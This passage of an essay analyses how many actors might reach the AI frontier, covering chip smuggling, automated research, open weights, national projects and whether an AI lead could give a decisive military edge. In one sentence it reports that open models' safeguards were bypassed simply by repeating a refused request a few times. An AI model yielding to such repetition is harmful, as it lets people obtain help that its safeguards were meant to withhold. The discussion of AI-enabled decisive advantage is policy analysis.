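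Export controls on chips could reduce the number of countries near the front, but some chips are smuggled past them. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Chinese developers have also come within a few months of the leaders with far less computing power. The controls may matter more if progress comes to depend on running huge numbers of AI systems as researchers, because each would need chips continuously. Chinese developers are also constrained by money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do from AI.

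A lead in automated research could shrink the leading group fastest. Epoch AI reports that the value of the work coding agents do for OpenAI's researchers, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. If that work speeds up research and rivals can't match it, k in the formula above rises. But Kembery describes a possible "slipstream effect", in which AI-driven research at the front finds more efficient algorithms that reduce the computing everyone else needs. Whether the lead results in fewer actors or more would then depend on how well the leader keeps its methods secret.

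Open release and leaks permanently increase the number of actors. Published weights give their users nearly everything the model can do, because the open models' safeguards were easy to bypass in the institute's tests (repeating a refused request a few times was enough). Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a better one, doesn't require theft. A leader could prevent it by keeping its best model to itself, but would lose the revenue that pays for the next one.

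Government programmes could reduce the number of actors by merging a country's companies, or increase it by prompting other countries to start their own projects. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of misuse as low if the United States runs a single national project and high if governments leave private developers alone. They rate the danger of war as high in the first case and medium in the second. These ratings are their own judgements, though they fit the difference between the two counts. A national project keeps dangerous models from small groups but makes rival states more afraid of what the leader will do with its advantage.

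### Nobody has forecast military decisiveness

Training compute, benchmark scores, spending and lags are all proxies, and none of them measures how large a lead one state would need to disarm another. We can't infer from a ten-point lead on Epoch AI's index whether its holder could find every Russian submarine, and the UK institute's simulated networks have no defenders. Barnett and Scher list turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage as one of the main difficulties of a national project, but don't explain how to do it. Delaney's 70 per cent concerns whether China would *expect* to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. Governments act on such expectations, so the figure is relevant to the risk of a first strike, but it is not an estimate of whether the expectation would be right.

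The history of nuclear weapons suggests that even a long lead may not be enough to stop a rival from catching up. The United States had the only atomic bombs for 49 months, from July 1945 to August 1949, and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. It had few bombs at first, and a war would have been costly and unpopular. An AI developer with a four-month lead would have much less time to turn software into working weapons. That might still be enough time if the software could do the damage by itself or build the weapons far faster than people can. In that case, the second state or company to reach that level might gain very little from doing so, and even if seven firms were within ten points of one another, only one might keep its power.
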